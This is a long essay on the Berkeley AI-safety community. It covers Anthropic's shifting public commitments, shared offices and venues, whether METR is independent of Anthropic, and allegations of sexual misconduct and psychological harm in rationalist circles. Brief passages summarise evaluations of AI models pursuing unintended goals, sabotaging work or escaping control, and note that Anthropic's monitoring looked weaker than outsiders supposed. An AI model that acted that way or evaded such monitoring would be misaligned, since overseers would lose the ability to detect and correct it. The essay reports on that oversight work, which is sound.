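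Investors seem to have heard something else. A leaked pitch document predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. One critic thought Amodei could not honestly have told investors this while telling Moskovitz that Anthropic would not take a meaningful lead. Gwern saw no direct contradiction, because a company could keep its best model private, use it to stay ahead and release it only if a competitor became a threat. Another participant thought start-ups routinely exaggerate to investors. That would make the pitch less damning, but it would also give other backers a reason to discount what the same executives told them.

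The plan may have changed soon after these conversations. According to the founders, Amodei and Christiano began discussing limits on Anthropic's models in late 2022, at about the time Amodei spoke to Gwern. They first considered stopping scaling at a certain point until researchers had solved particular safety problems, then decided that a series of thresholds with increasingly strict precautions made more sense. Christiano developed the idea separately so that other companies would be more likely to adopt it, and Anthropic published its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

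The new policy tied Anthropic's progress to its safety measures but did not require the company to stay behind anyone. Gwern and Moskovitz could therefore be accurately recalling an intention that Amodei sincerely held and later dropped. He may also have spoken loosely, or let important supporters believe what they wanted to. The public evidence does not settle which. Each possibility is bad for people who relied on what he said, since Anthropic does not seem to have told them that anything had changed.

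### The release of Claude 3

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it set "new industry benchmarks". The company also said being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society. Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called the results "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year or so since its release.

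Readers on LessWrong soon noticed that Anthropic had mostly compared its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, with the original GPT-4 from March 2023. OpenAI had since released a stronger version, GPT-4 Turbo, and a footnote in Anthropic's announcement acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for it. One reader compiled the published figures and found that a version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test with results for both. Another tested the models on 267 word puzzles from The New York Times, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Opus did much better than the original GPT-4 on a test of graduate-level science questions, but GPT-4 Turbo had no published score on that test.

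Claude 3 therefore did not clearly break even the strict version of the promise. Anthropic's defenders could say that it had released a model about as good as one its main rival already sold. Critics replied that if Claude 3 was the best model available, Anthropic had advanced the frontier, and if it was not, the announcement was misleading. They asked the company to say plainly whether it intended to push capabilities forward.

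Some people thought that Anthropic had always talked about staying near the frontier, and that hopeful people in the community had turned this into a promise to stay behind it as the story passed from person to person. This probably explains some of the confusion, since many people who repeated the promise had never spoken to Amodei, but it cannot explain the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern, who had spoken to him.

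Others cared less about whether a promise existed than about what Anthropic had gained from people believing in one. Engineers worried about AI would rather join a lab that was not racing, and investors like Moskovitz would rather fund one. Critics argued that if leaders knew about a misunderstanding that brought in staff and money, they had a duty to correct it. There is no good evidence of how many people joined or invested because of that misunderstanding. When asked, one participant said that because of the argument they would probably stop sharing research ideas with Anthropic for a while to see how things worked out.

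### Changes to the written commitments

Anthropic has also changed its written policies, which are easier to check than private assurances. In its 2023 policy, the company classified models by how dangerous they might be and promised to define the fourth level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but had not publicly defined the fourth level. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* presented this as a broken promise. One reader wondered whether it technically was one, since Anthropic said it had applied the protections as a precaution, without determining that the model needed them. Critics could quote the policy and defenders could cite the wording of the release, but nobody can check a conversation from 2022 that way.

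Anthropic made a larger change in 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* relays an Axios report that the company had revised its promise to delay models that might cause a catastrophe, and would now delay them only while it believed it had "a significant lead". Mowshowitz found a similar position in the prospectus that October. By his reading, Anthropic will not slow down at the frontier on its own and wants any restraint to apply to the whole industry. This position makes sense if a pause by one company would only hand the lead to less careful rivals, but it differs greatly from what Moskovitz thought he had been told.

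In the filmed conversation, one founder said an important early lesson was to "make less promises and keep more of them". Some employees have been similarly cautious in their commitments to the company. The one who joined in 2021 wrote a list beforehand of what would make him quit, and later added to it. The list includes a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or misleading the public about it. He also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. When he mentioned this on LessWrong, another user asked what could count as a violation if the 2026 revision did not, given that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome.

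Moskovitz, a large investor who attended board meetings as an observer, had more access than almost any other outsider. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Moskovitz told the Times that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety". He had written on social media that he worried Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control.

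## Shared offices, Lighthaven and the independence of evaluators

In August 2021 Lightcone Infrastructure opened an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk, effective altruism and rationalist projects. People in these groups had been meeting in each other's homes for more than a decade. An office has a lease, a budget and someone who controls access, so it can keep running after the friendships that started it end.

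### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Rent, food and contractors for the Lightcone offices cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone's head, Habryka (2023), estimated in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that 500 to 600 people had used the space, including guests and partygoers. FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. In an EA Forum discussion, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Lightcone named Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its usual funders, joined in 2022 by Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

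Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023. Habryka then published the internal messages in which he and his colleague Ben Pace had explained why. He thought the offices were valuable only if the community around them was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and he no longer trusted that it was. The collapse of FTX had strengthened his doubts. He also worried about Anthropic, whose plan, as he understood it, was to do a lot of capabilities research and then be more careful than everyone else when AI became dangerous. The plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he thought he could judge their character only slightly better than he could have judged that of FTX's leaders.

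Habryka thought the offices had made the community more exclusive. With Lightcone and Constellation offering space, and more money and status around, even he worried about being left out of some inner circle. He gave in to strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and came to think this was probably a terrible mistake. His account is unusually good evidence of insularity because he controlled entry. But he did not say how many people he had turned away, and he suspected that some of his unhappiness was nostalgia for a less professional community.

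Habryka also said that several influential people had asked him to delete posts on LessWrong, the community's main website, or threaten their authors with moderation. One topic of these posts was how OpenAI did not seem to take alignment seriously. None of the people who complained had first left a comment arguing against the post. Habryka did not name them or say whether they had friends at OpenAI, so their motive could have been friendship, fear of bad publicity or something else.

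Pace's reasons were more practical. Running two sites took too much time, and he had seen few new projects come out of the office except among people with a long history together. If he was right, the office mostly served people who already knew each other. They also seem to have stayed together after it closed, since one reader understood that the tenants had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders.

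### What happens at Constellation

Constellation is now the more important workplace. In *Open Thread 406*, Scott Alexander described it as an office building that hosts much of the Bay Area's AI safety work. According to The Impact Job's *All Employers*, more than 200 people from dozens of organisations use it each week, and hundreds of other researchers make shorter visits each year. They come from nonprofits, universities, government and industry. Dozens of people from its past programmes have taken safety jobs at organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study how dangerous the labs' models are. The same programmes therefore train some of the labs' staff and some of the people who check the labs' work.

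Constellation gives lab staff a place to work, and its research programmes team supports the Anthropic Fellows Program, the OpenAI Fellowship and Constellation's own Astra Fellowship. Guest speakers at its programmes have included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR. An early-career researcher could meet a lab scientist, an evaluator and a funder there without already knowing anyone in Berkeley.

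Anyone who works full-time on AI safety can apply for Constellation's visiting fellowship, even if they know nobody there. The fellowship lasts three to six months and covers travel, housing and weekday meals. Fellows must generally work from its office at least three days a week. This is a fairer way in than a vacancy in a group house, though it doesn't help people who don't yet have a job in the field or can't move to Berkeley for several months.

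### Who goes to Lighthaven

Lightcone had planned to move its offices to the Rose Garden Inn, the run-down hotel that became Lighthaven. The New York Times described it as a gated complex of five buildings with a small park. According to a legal complaint, a company owned by Lightcone bought it with money from Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's share paid the deposit, which was later returned under a court settlement. Tallinn's money was a loan, and in 2023 Lightcone said it owed him either about $16 million or the hotel.

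Tallinn had invested early in Anthropic. Habryka still published his doubts about the company while Lightcone owed Tallinn money and relied on grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had also invested in Anthropic. This is one case, and Habryka is more outspoken than most people who run nonprofits, but it counts against the idea that the network's funding keeps recipients from voicing criticism.

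Yudkowsky has an office at Lighthaven, but the easiest way in is to attend an event. The site has hosted conferences, training for researchers, and a month-long residency for 41 new bloggers who had to publish every day. LessOnline, held every spring, is for people who write and comment on rationalist websites. In *LessOnline 2026*, nomagicpill describes frontier lab employees having dinner with cinematographers and the founders of hedge funds and start-ups. The writer also had one conversation about life inside a frontier lab, including the long hours and the weight that staff felt on their shoulders, and another about how much national security officials understood about AI.

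The writer found everyone approachable and thought only misplaced fear stopped people from talking to the community's minor celebrities. Habryka's account is less positive. Both could be accurate, since anyone at a weekend conference can start a conversation, while the people running an office have to choose who stays. A guest who enjoyed the weekend is also more likely to write about it than one who spent it alone. Nothing in the account suggests that lab employees revealed anything confidential, but a guest who heard such information would probably not publish it.

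Thornton (2026), in *Public hands*, describes going with a friend in September 2026 to an evening event at Lighthaven for people who feared that AI would kill them. The moderator spoke of 500 guests, but she counted about 70. When he asked sceptics to raise their hands, she and her friend did, and the organisers sent them to another room with one of the panellists. She thought this was meant to get doubters out of sight, though it could also have been a chance to argue with them properly. Her article is satire by someone who disliked the place from the start, so its details are more useful than its judgments. Posters around the buildings advertised a march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's to demand a pause in AI development, which suggests that people who protest against the labs use the same venue as people who work at them.

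### The Curve

The Curve is an annual conference that tries to mix these people with the rest of the country. The 2026 event took place in Berkeley from 2 to 4 October. Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve* lists speakers including the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, Noam Brown of OpenAI, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, and the chief executive of Coefficient Giving. It also lists two members of Congress, the president of a large trade union, a Washington Post reporter, a campaigner for parents, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci.

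That list makes it hard to call the event a private party for rationalists, but the organisers choose everyone who attends. Tickets cost from $450 to $6,000, with discounts for people who cannot pay. Journalists apply like everyone else and normally wear a press badge. Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. This lets a lab employee speak more freely than her company would like, and it also prevents outsiders from tracing what she passed on, or to whom.

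Critics and officials who attend get to talk at length with people who build AI, which used to require friends in Berkeley. They may also find it harder to attack those people afterwards. This hardly matters for most guests, since nobody expects a union president to be neutral about AI companies, but it matters much more for organisations whose usefulness depends on being neutral.

### Friends who check each other's work

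METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and its head, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has tested models for the labs. It also helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and now reviews reports that Anthropic writes under that policy, so it is partly checking how well its own idea works.

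Redwood Research works on ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do. Its work is useful only if labs adopt it, so Redwood has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works at Constellation, which hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises the candour of this disclosure but argues that it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to withdraw, and so might one whose boss had. Gyges doesn't show that any particular METR reviewer has such a history with someone at Anthropic. It is still reasonable to ask whether METR meets this standard, and METR could answer by letting an outside firm examine its conflicts, as Gyges suggests.

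Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, who had proposed in September 2026 that every frontier lab give evaluators such as METR employee-level access. Amodei compared this to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges thought the comparison was absurd, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. Neither objection depends on whether staff at METR and Anthropic know each other.

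Critics also point to several financial links between METR and Anthropic. They are of very different strength.

| Link | What critics point to | What weakens the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of models | Labs give METR credits that Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars | METR uses them for research and takes no cash from AI companies |
| Coefficient Giving | It funded the Alignment Research Center, and also a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million | Gyges cannot prove that it meant RAND's money for METR |
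| Holden Karnofsky | METR thanked him in early work; he now works at Anthropic and is married to its president | He no longer runs the funder |
| Anthropic shares | Wealthy backers of AI safety groups own them | METR also has many donors with no obvious stake in Anthropic |

On X, the commentator Bass (2026) made the most sweeping version of the last charge, alleging that Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion made up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and that METR was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's account of its funding contradicts the payroll claim. Its listed funders include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Some of its donors follow recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much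 of Tallinn's giving. METR therefore has some indirect connection to money invested in Anthropic, but that is very different from being paid by the company.

As another precaution at METR, Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest. When she left OpenAI, she had signed an agreement that restricted criticism of the company, although she later understood from lawyers that it was probably unenforceable.

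METR also has detailed rules to stop confidential information from leaking. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have access to the most sensitive facts about unreleased models, and they refer to those models by codename. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and the policy includes a warning about poor soundproofing. These precautions are sensible in a shared building, but they cannot stop a friendship from affecting how a reviewer interprets the evidence.

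### Whether the access depends on the ties

The best argument for tolerating the ties is that evaluators need a lab's cooperation to see more than the public does. They rely on labs to share unreleased models, internal documents and evidence of embarrassing failures, and labs are more likely to do this for people they trust. Evaluators also need to know what to ask for. A reviewer who regularly has lunch with lab researchers may hear how they monitor their models in practice, while an auditor without those ties would have to work it out from documents.

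There is some evidence that METR's access has improved as the relationship has developed. METR has said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot and should not count as an audit, because it had limited access and had agreed to keep its findings confidential. By October 2025 Anthropic was publishing METR's review alongside its own risk assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own was very low but not negligible. Karnofsky was one of the four people who wrote it, so METR was reviewing work by the man who had run Open Philanthropy when it funded METR's parent organisation.

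But friendship can't fully explain METR's access. Four companies, including Google and Meta, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. Meta, formerly Facebook, had been Alexander's example of a company that cared less about safety. Its participation suggests that a company doesn't need to be especially close to the Berkeley community to cooperate. It may want the credibility of an outside review, or worry about looking worse than its competitors.

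### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are a good test of both arguments. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October and covered misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

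Jurkovic and colleagues wrote this although Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. Reviewers who mainly wanted to please friends at Anthropic would probably not have written "far from adequate" or told the public that unpublished examples made the company look worse.

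A sceptic could reply that METR still gave Anthropic the verdict it most needed, that the risk was low, and that a company can accept criticism of its methods more easily than a warning that its product is dangerous. A second team with no ties to Anthropic would have to review the same material to show whether METR honestly agreed or was being tactful, and no such review appears to exist. However, the reason METR gave for its verdict concerns the model's abilities, which outsiders can test once a model is released, so they do not have to rely entirely on METR's judgment of Anthropic's character or internal controls.

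The review is weaker evidence that close ties bring good access. The reviewers described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Any friendships had not given them broad access to the company's systems.

In October 2026, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic kept no veto over their published risk analysis. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data to examine the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning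 threshold. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings.

Better access therefore did not make METR noticeably gentler, at least in the first few weeks. The harder test will come later, because an evaluator who arrives at Anthropic with no friends there will probably have several after a year of working beside its staff. Embedding reviewers thus creates the kind of tie that critics already worry about. Replacing the embedded team periodically would help, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

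Cotra, who moved to METR from Open Philanthropy, has proposed relying less on evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued, speaking for herself, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might seize control. If companies published more of their evidence, outsiders could check a reviewer's reasoning without having to decide whether she was too friendly with the people she reviewed. But some evidence would help competitors or hackers if published. The public still has to trust someone about whatever stays secret, so METR's social ties still matter.

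### Anthropic's share sale and its critics

Until recently, most of the money in this network came from a few rich donors, some of whom had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's own staff may soon be able to give more. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the co-founders' promised gift of 80% of their shares at $112 billion, using the price set for the November 2026 sale. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a new public benefit fund. The $10 million that METR received through RAND is less than one ten-thousandth of the co-founders' pledge.

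Much of this money may go to other causes. Kaplan recalled that he and Dario Amodei had discussed which charities did the most good while sharing a car as doctoral students. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and the philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that it was a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. Still, people who joined Anthropic because they feared AI are likely to give something to AI safety, and even a small fraction of the money would be enormous by the field's standards.

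METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This rule is costly because those employees are about to become some of the richest potential supporters of its work. Organisations without such a rule could outgrow METR and offer its staff higher salaries. The rule also does not mention former employees, so someone who had left Anthropic with most of her wealth in its shares could apparently still donate, even though a damaging review of the company might make her poorer.

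Groups that campaign against the labs face a different choice when lab employees offer them money. An Anthropic employee who wants AI to slow down might pay for a march on her own employer, and refusing her money would only weaken the campaign. But a group that came to depend on such gifts would have to consider how its donors would react before it called for them to resign, or for the government to restrict the company whose shares paid for its office. It might soften its criticism without anyone asking it to, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because there would be no record of statements it never drafted.

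For now these are predictions. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

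## Reports of misconduct and the charge of a closed circle

Friends in the Berkeley circle could help a newcomer find a room, a job or a grant. Two magazines reported that the same friendships made it hard to complain about sexual misconduct. TIME published an investigation of effective altruism in February 2023, and Bloomberg Businessweek followed in March with an article on people who fear an AI apocalypse.

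### What the two investigations found

TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Many of the women wanted anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the best jobs. TIME checked their accounts against documents and screenshots from the time, and with others involved and people the women had told soon afterwards. Even when such checks show that a woman gave the same account early on, they can't always establish what happened in private.

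One woman said that an influential effective altruist, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She was surprised that she was expected to stay at his home, where she says he made a sexual remark to her. Her account is one of the better supported, because a man later wrote publicly that he was the person she described and reflected on his mistakes around attraction and power.

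The case TIME described in most detail took place in a shared Victorian house in San Francisco. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and others were AI researchers or company founders. In late 2021, an ex-girlfriend of a man who co-led the house accused him of sexual misconduct. His co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, and she recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned against the co-leader. The police confirmed that the women had filed two reports but would not release the reports. The man denied both allegations. He said his ex-girlfriend had accused him only months after a messy breakup, and that his co-leader was using the accusations to keep control of the house.

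The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One of them reasoned that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with an offender was between 27% and 96%. The arithmetic is correct for about 31 housemates, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 96%. But the residents needed to know how likely it was that this man had done what two women said he did, and a figure for the general population doesn't take their testimony into account.

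The residents then brought in a mediator. Both women felt that she doubted them and was worried about the man's career, and one recalled her saying never to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words and that she believed the women. She said she often advises against involving the police because it can be retraumatising. She recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man did.

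For Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*, Huet (2023) interviewed eight women at all levels of the rationalist, EA and AI safety scene. Five alleged sexual assault or misconduct by men in the scene. Huet reported that the scene overlapped heavily with the Bay Area's AI industry, including founders, executives, investors and researchers. Women who had gone to the police or to community mediators said they were ostracised and the men were protected.

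The most serious claim of professional retaliation comes from one anonymous woman. She said that after she confronted a prominent AI researcher about sexual abuse, employers withdrew job offers, organisers cancelled her talks, and she lost invitations to AI events. If her account is right, the circle could damage the career of someone who complained. But retaliation would be hard to prove even if it happened, because people who withdraw an offer rarely give the real reason.

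Sonia Joseph, who also described Lighthaven to The New York Times, gave her account under her own name. She said that an AI researcher she had dated committed sexual misconduct against her, and that people questioned her mental health to discredit her after she reported him to the police. She and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher at Google Brain, spoke to both magazines, so TIME's seven women and Bloomberg's eight are fewer than fifteen people in total.

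### Why complaining could cost so much

Suppose a woman in Berkeley shares a house with a colleague, his friend manages her grant, and most of her friends go to the same parties. If she accuses him of misconduct, she may have to move out, find a new reference and explain herself to everyone she knows. At a large company, she could complain to human resources and go home to people who had never met him. The people who hear her complaint in Berkeley may also have more to lose, because believing her could mean evicting a friend or falling out with a funder.

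A participant in the EA Forum's discussion of the TIME article listed other risks. The movement was young and mostly male, drug use was a problem, and many people ran small projects funded by someone else in the community instead of working for a larger organisation. Larger organisations are more likely to employ someone whose job is to investigate complaints, though they don't guarantee good behaviour.

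Several women blamed polyamory, the practice of having several partners with everyone's consent. Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to persuade her to join a polyamorous relationship, and that they shamed or pressured her when she declined. Many women in the community choose polyamory happily, but it is more worrying when the man proposing it can influence a younger woman's funding or career, because she may not feel free to refuse.

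Fear of AI could make people even less willing to act. Joseph told Huet that when she asked about stories of misconduct by leading men, her peers dismissed the misconduct as a minor flaw compared with an AI apocalypse. The anonymous woman said people told her that allegations like hers were bad for AI safety. This argument could excuse almost anything, since any harm to one person looks small next to human extinction. It also depends on the accused man being hard to replace, and leaves out the work the field loses if women leave because of him.

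These pressures are probably strongest in group houses and small nonprofits. A lab with thousands of employees has formal complaint procedures, and most of its managers don't live with the people they hire. But an employee of such a lab who is assaulted at a party by someone from another organisation may still have to rely on the community to handle the complaint.

### CFAR and Brent Dill

The best-documented case is CFAR's handling of complaints against Brent Dill, and CFAR published a long account of its mistakes. Dill moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley in 2014. He attended two CFAR workshops and was a volunteer or contractor at three other events. He befriended some of the staff and told several people there that he hoped to take control of the organisation one day. At the time, they mostly thought this was harmless.

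In 2017 CFAR let Dill help at a camp for high school students, although many staff already thought he was sometimes manipulative. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. The student had decided not to go by the time other staff intervened. CFAR did not invite Dill to work with young people again, but it didn't ban him from its other events.

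In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners accused him of abuse in a complaint to CFAR's disputes panel, which consisted of a CFAR employee and two outside volunteers. In April the panel recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The leaders did not know that the complaint was about abuse, because the panel had left the allegations out of its report for privacy reasons. They later admitted that the report read much like a press release for Dill and should have made them suspicious.

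That September, three posts on the blogging site Medium publicised allegations against Dill. Huet reported that two people, both 19 during their relationships with him and about half his age, said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sexual situations. The panel circulated a summary of its earlier investigation, which largely cleared him and said people should see him as "an ally". After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a response it called "terribly inadequate", disbanded the panel and banned Dill from its events. CFAR concluded that the allegations were credible and that he had abused at least two partners physically, sexually and emotionally. Dill did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

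The panel had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners, so it could easily miss a pattern. It also praised Dill's value to the community, which had no bearing on whether he had abused anyone. CFAR thinks he put considerable effort into manipulating its staff and sometimes succeeded. So his friendships there probably helped him, although an inquiry this badly designed might also have cleared a stranger.

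Dill attended at least two CFAR parties after the complaint. CFAR knew of no serious harm resulting from his contact with the organization, but many people said they had met him at its events or trusted him more because they saw him there.

CFAR promised to choose its guests more cautiously and made it easier for staff to veto an invitation. A CFAR staff member later wrote that he and Anna Salamon had spent hundreds of hours on the case and had tried hard to describe publicly what they did wrong. A critic answered that CFAR's early statements had understated the mistakes and that its 2019 progress report at first left the case out. Salamon has warned that adults should not expect CFAR to vet its events especially carefully.

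### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described psychological harm in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). As MIRI's leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner, the institute grew secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, saying that discussing it could bring the danger closer. Her work also involved thinking about AI systems that might torture enormous numbers of people.

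In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break that involved psychedelic drugs. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had been in psychiatric hospitals. She linked two suicides in the wider community to extreme guilt and attempts at mental self-improvement.

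In a comment on her post, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, instead attributed the psychoses largely to the circle around Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI. Alexander alleged that this circle made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, encouraged them to take drugs and discouraged psychiatric treatment. He admitted he did not have hard evidence for all of this. After talking to Vassar, who disagreed, Alexander added that they both thought there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network. He still suspected that Vassar's ideas had contributed unintentionally, which Vassar denied.

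Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021) that before she talked much with Vassar, she had taken psychedelics and already thought that people around her were behaving harmfully. Two others who had been psychotic and knew Vassar said he was not the main cause. A third cited a fixation on Vassar but had spoken to him very little. Friends who were in touch with Vassar had decided to send Taylor to hospital, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that his circle opposed treatment. At least two other former MIRI employees had become psychotic without much contact with him.

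Nobody can tell from memory how much of a person's illness came from drugs, lost sleep, frightening work or particular friends. Taylor's account is therefore strong evidence of what MIRI asked of her, but less so of what made her ill. Alexander's explanation doesn't clear the community either, because he says Vassar's circle recruited from the social network around MIRI and CFAR. He and Taylor disagree about which people in that network caused the harm.

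People who had worked at MIRI and CFAR were also divided. One MIRI leader thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. A former employee of both was confident that Leverage Research, a group Taylor had compared them to, had caused much more widespread psychological harm. Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google, and thought ordinary corporations often harm their employees too.

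Taylor's post had a score above 200 on LessWrong before Alexander replied. When she published her answer two months later, the post's score had fallen to 61, while his comment had 382. Readers may simply have found him persuasive, but most could not have checked what he said about Vassar, and his being one of the best-known writers in the community probably helped.

### Deference on AI risk

Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought that people also deferred to high-status members about AI. She told Huet she had never understood how people could tell whether their work was making AI safer. In her account, when respected people called AI risk vital, others went along. People who didn't follow the argument might conclude that they weren't smart enough, and agreeing could get them into "the cool kids group". Hesketh-Rowe was by then working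 at Leverage, which many rationalists distrusted, so she had reasons to be critical, but she had also led a central organisation in the movement and seen this deference from the inside.

Her explanation is plausible because AI safety researchers get little feedback on their work. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count malaria cases, but researchers who hope to prevent a catastrophe in 2040 have no comparable measure. They have to rely on respected colleagues to tell them whether their work is useful, and some of those colleagues may also decide whether they get grants.

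Taylor experienced a crude version of this. When she doubted that human-level AI would come soon, someone told her she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She later noted that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject that argument. Deference also makes agreement less informative, because if fifty people adopt a forecast out of admiration for the person who made it, their agreement adds little evidence to the original forecast.

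But deference among friends can't be the only reason people worry about AI. The machine learning researchers whom Katja Grace surveyed typically saw a real risk too, and most such researchers have no connection with Berkeley. Members of the circle also disagree openly about whether to slow AI down or work with the labs. Deference better explains why so many members treat AI as the most important problem.

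Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, objects to that priority. She argues that rich donors and a fairly uniform group of researchers have drawn attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from people AI already harms, such as victims of biased systems and badly paid data workers. She also criticises the movement for supporting companies that build the technology it says it fears. Some policies, such as requiring companies to disclose more about their models, could help with both kinds of harm. But money and researchers' time are limited, and a funder who mostly hears from friends worried about extinction may overlook the harms AI is already causing.

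### Comparison, reform and open criticism

Defenders of the community responded to the magazine articles by saying that sexual misconduct happens everywhere. Julia Wise, who handled complaints for the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. Nobody can calculate a rate from those roughly 140 complaints without knowing the movement's size and how many incidents go unreported. Some defenders also repeated Alexander's old argument that a reporter can find enough true stories about any large group to make it look bad.

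This argument is weaker for the small Bay Area rationalist scene than for effective altruists worldwide. Others pointed out that many victims never talk to the authorities or a journalist, so the published cases are probably a small part of the total. But many victims in other communities also stay silent, so this doesn't show that the community is worse than others. Showing that would require a survey of both this community and a comparable group, using the same questions, and the public evidence does not include one.

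The Centre had already acted in some of TIME's cases but had not known about some of the others. It said it had decided not to admit the man from the San Francisco house to future events, and that another man who resembled one of the accused had been banned for almost five years. Such bans help at conferences, but the Centre cannot stop someone from living in a private house, hosting parties or getting a job at an AI company.

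Wise preferred to keep restrictions private, because this limits the damage to someone's reputation if a complaint is wrong. But it also means a prospective housemate or employer may not hear about a valid complaint. A confidential service that people could consult before hiring or moving in would reduce this problem, though it would need strict rules to avoid becoming a blacklist.

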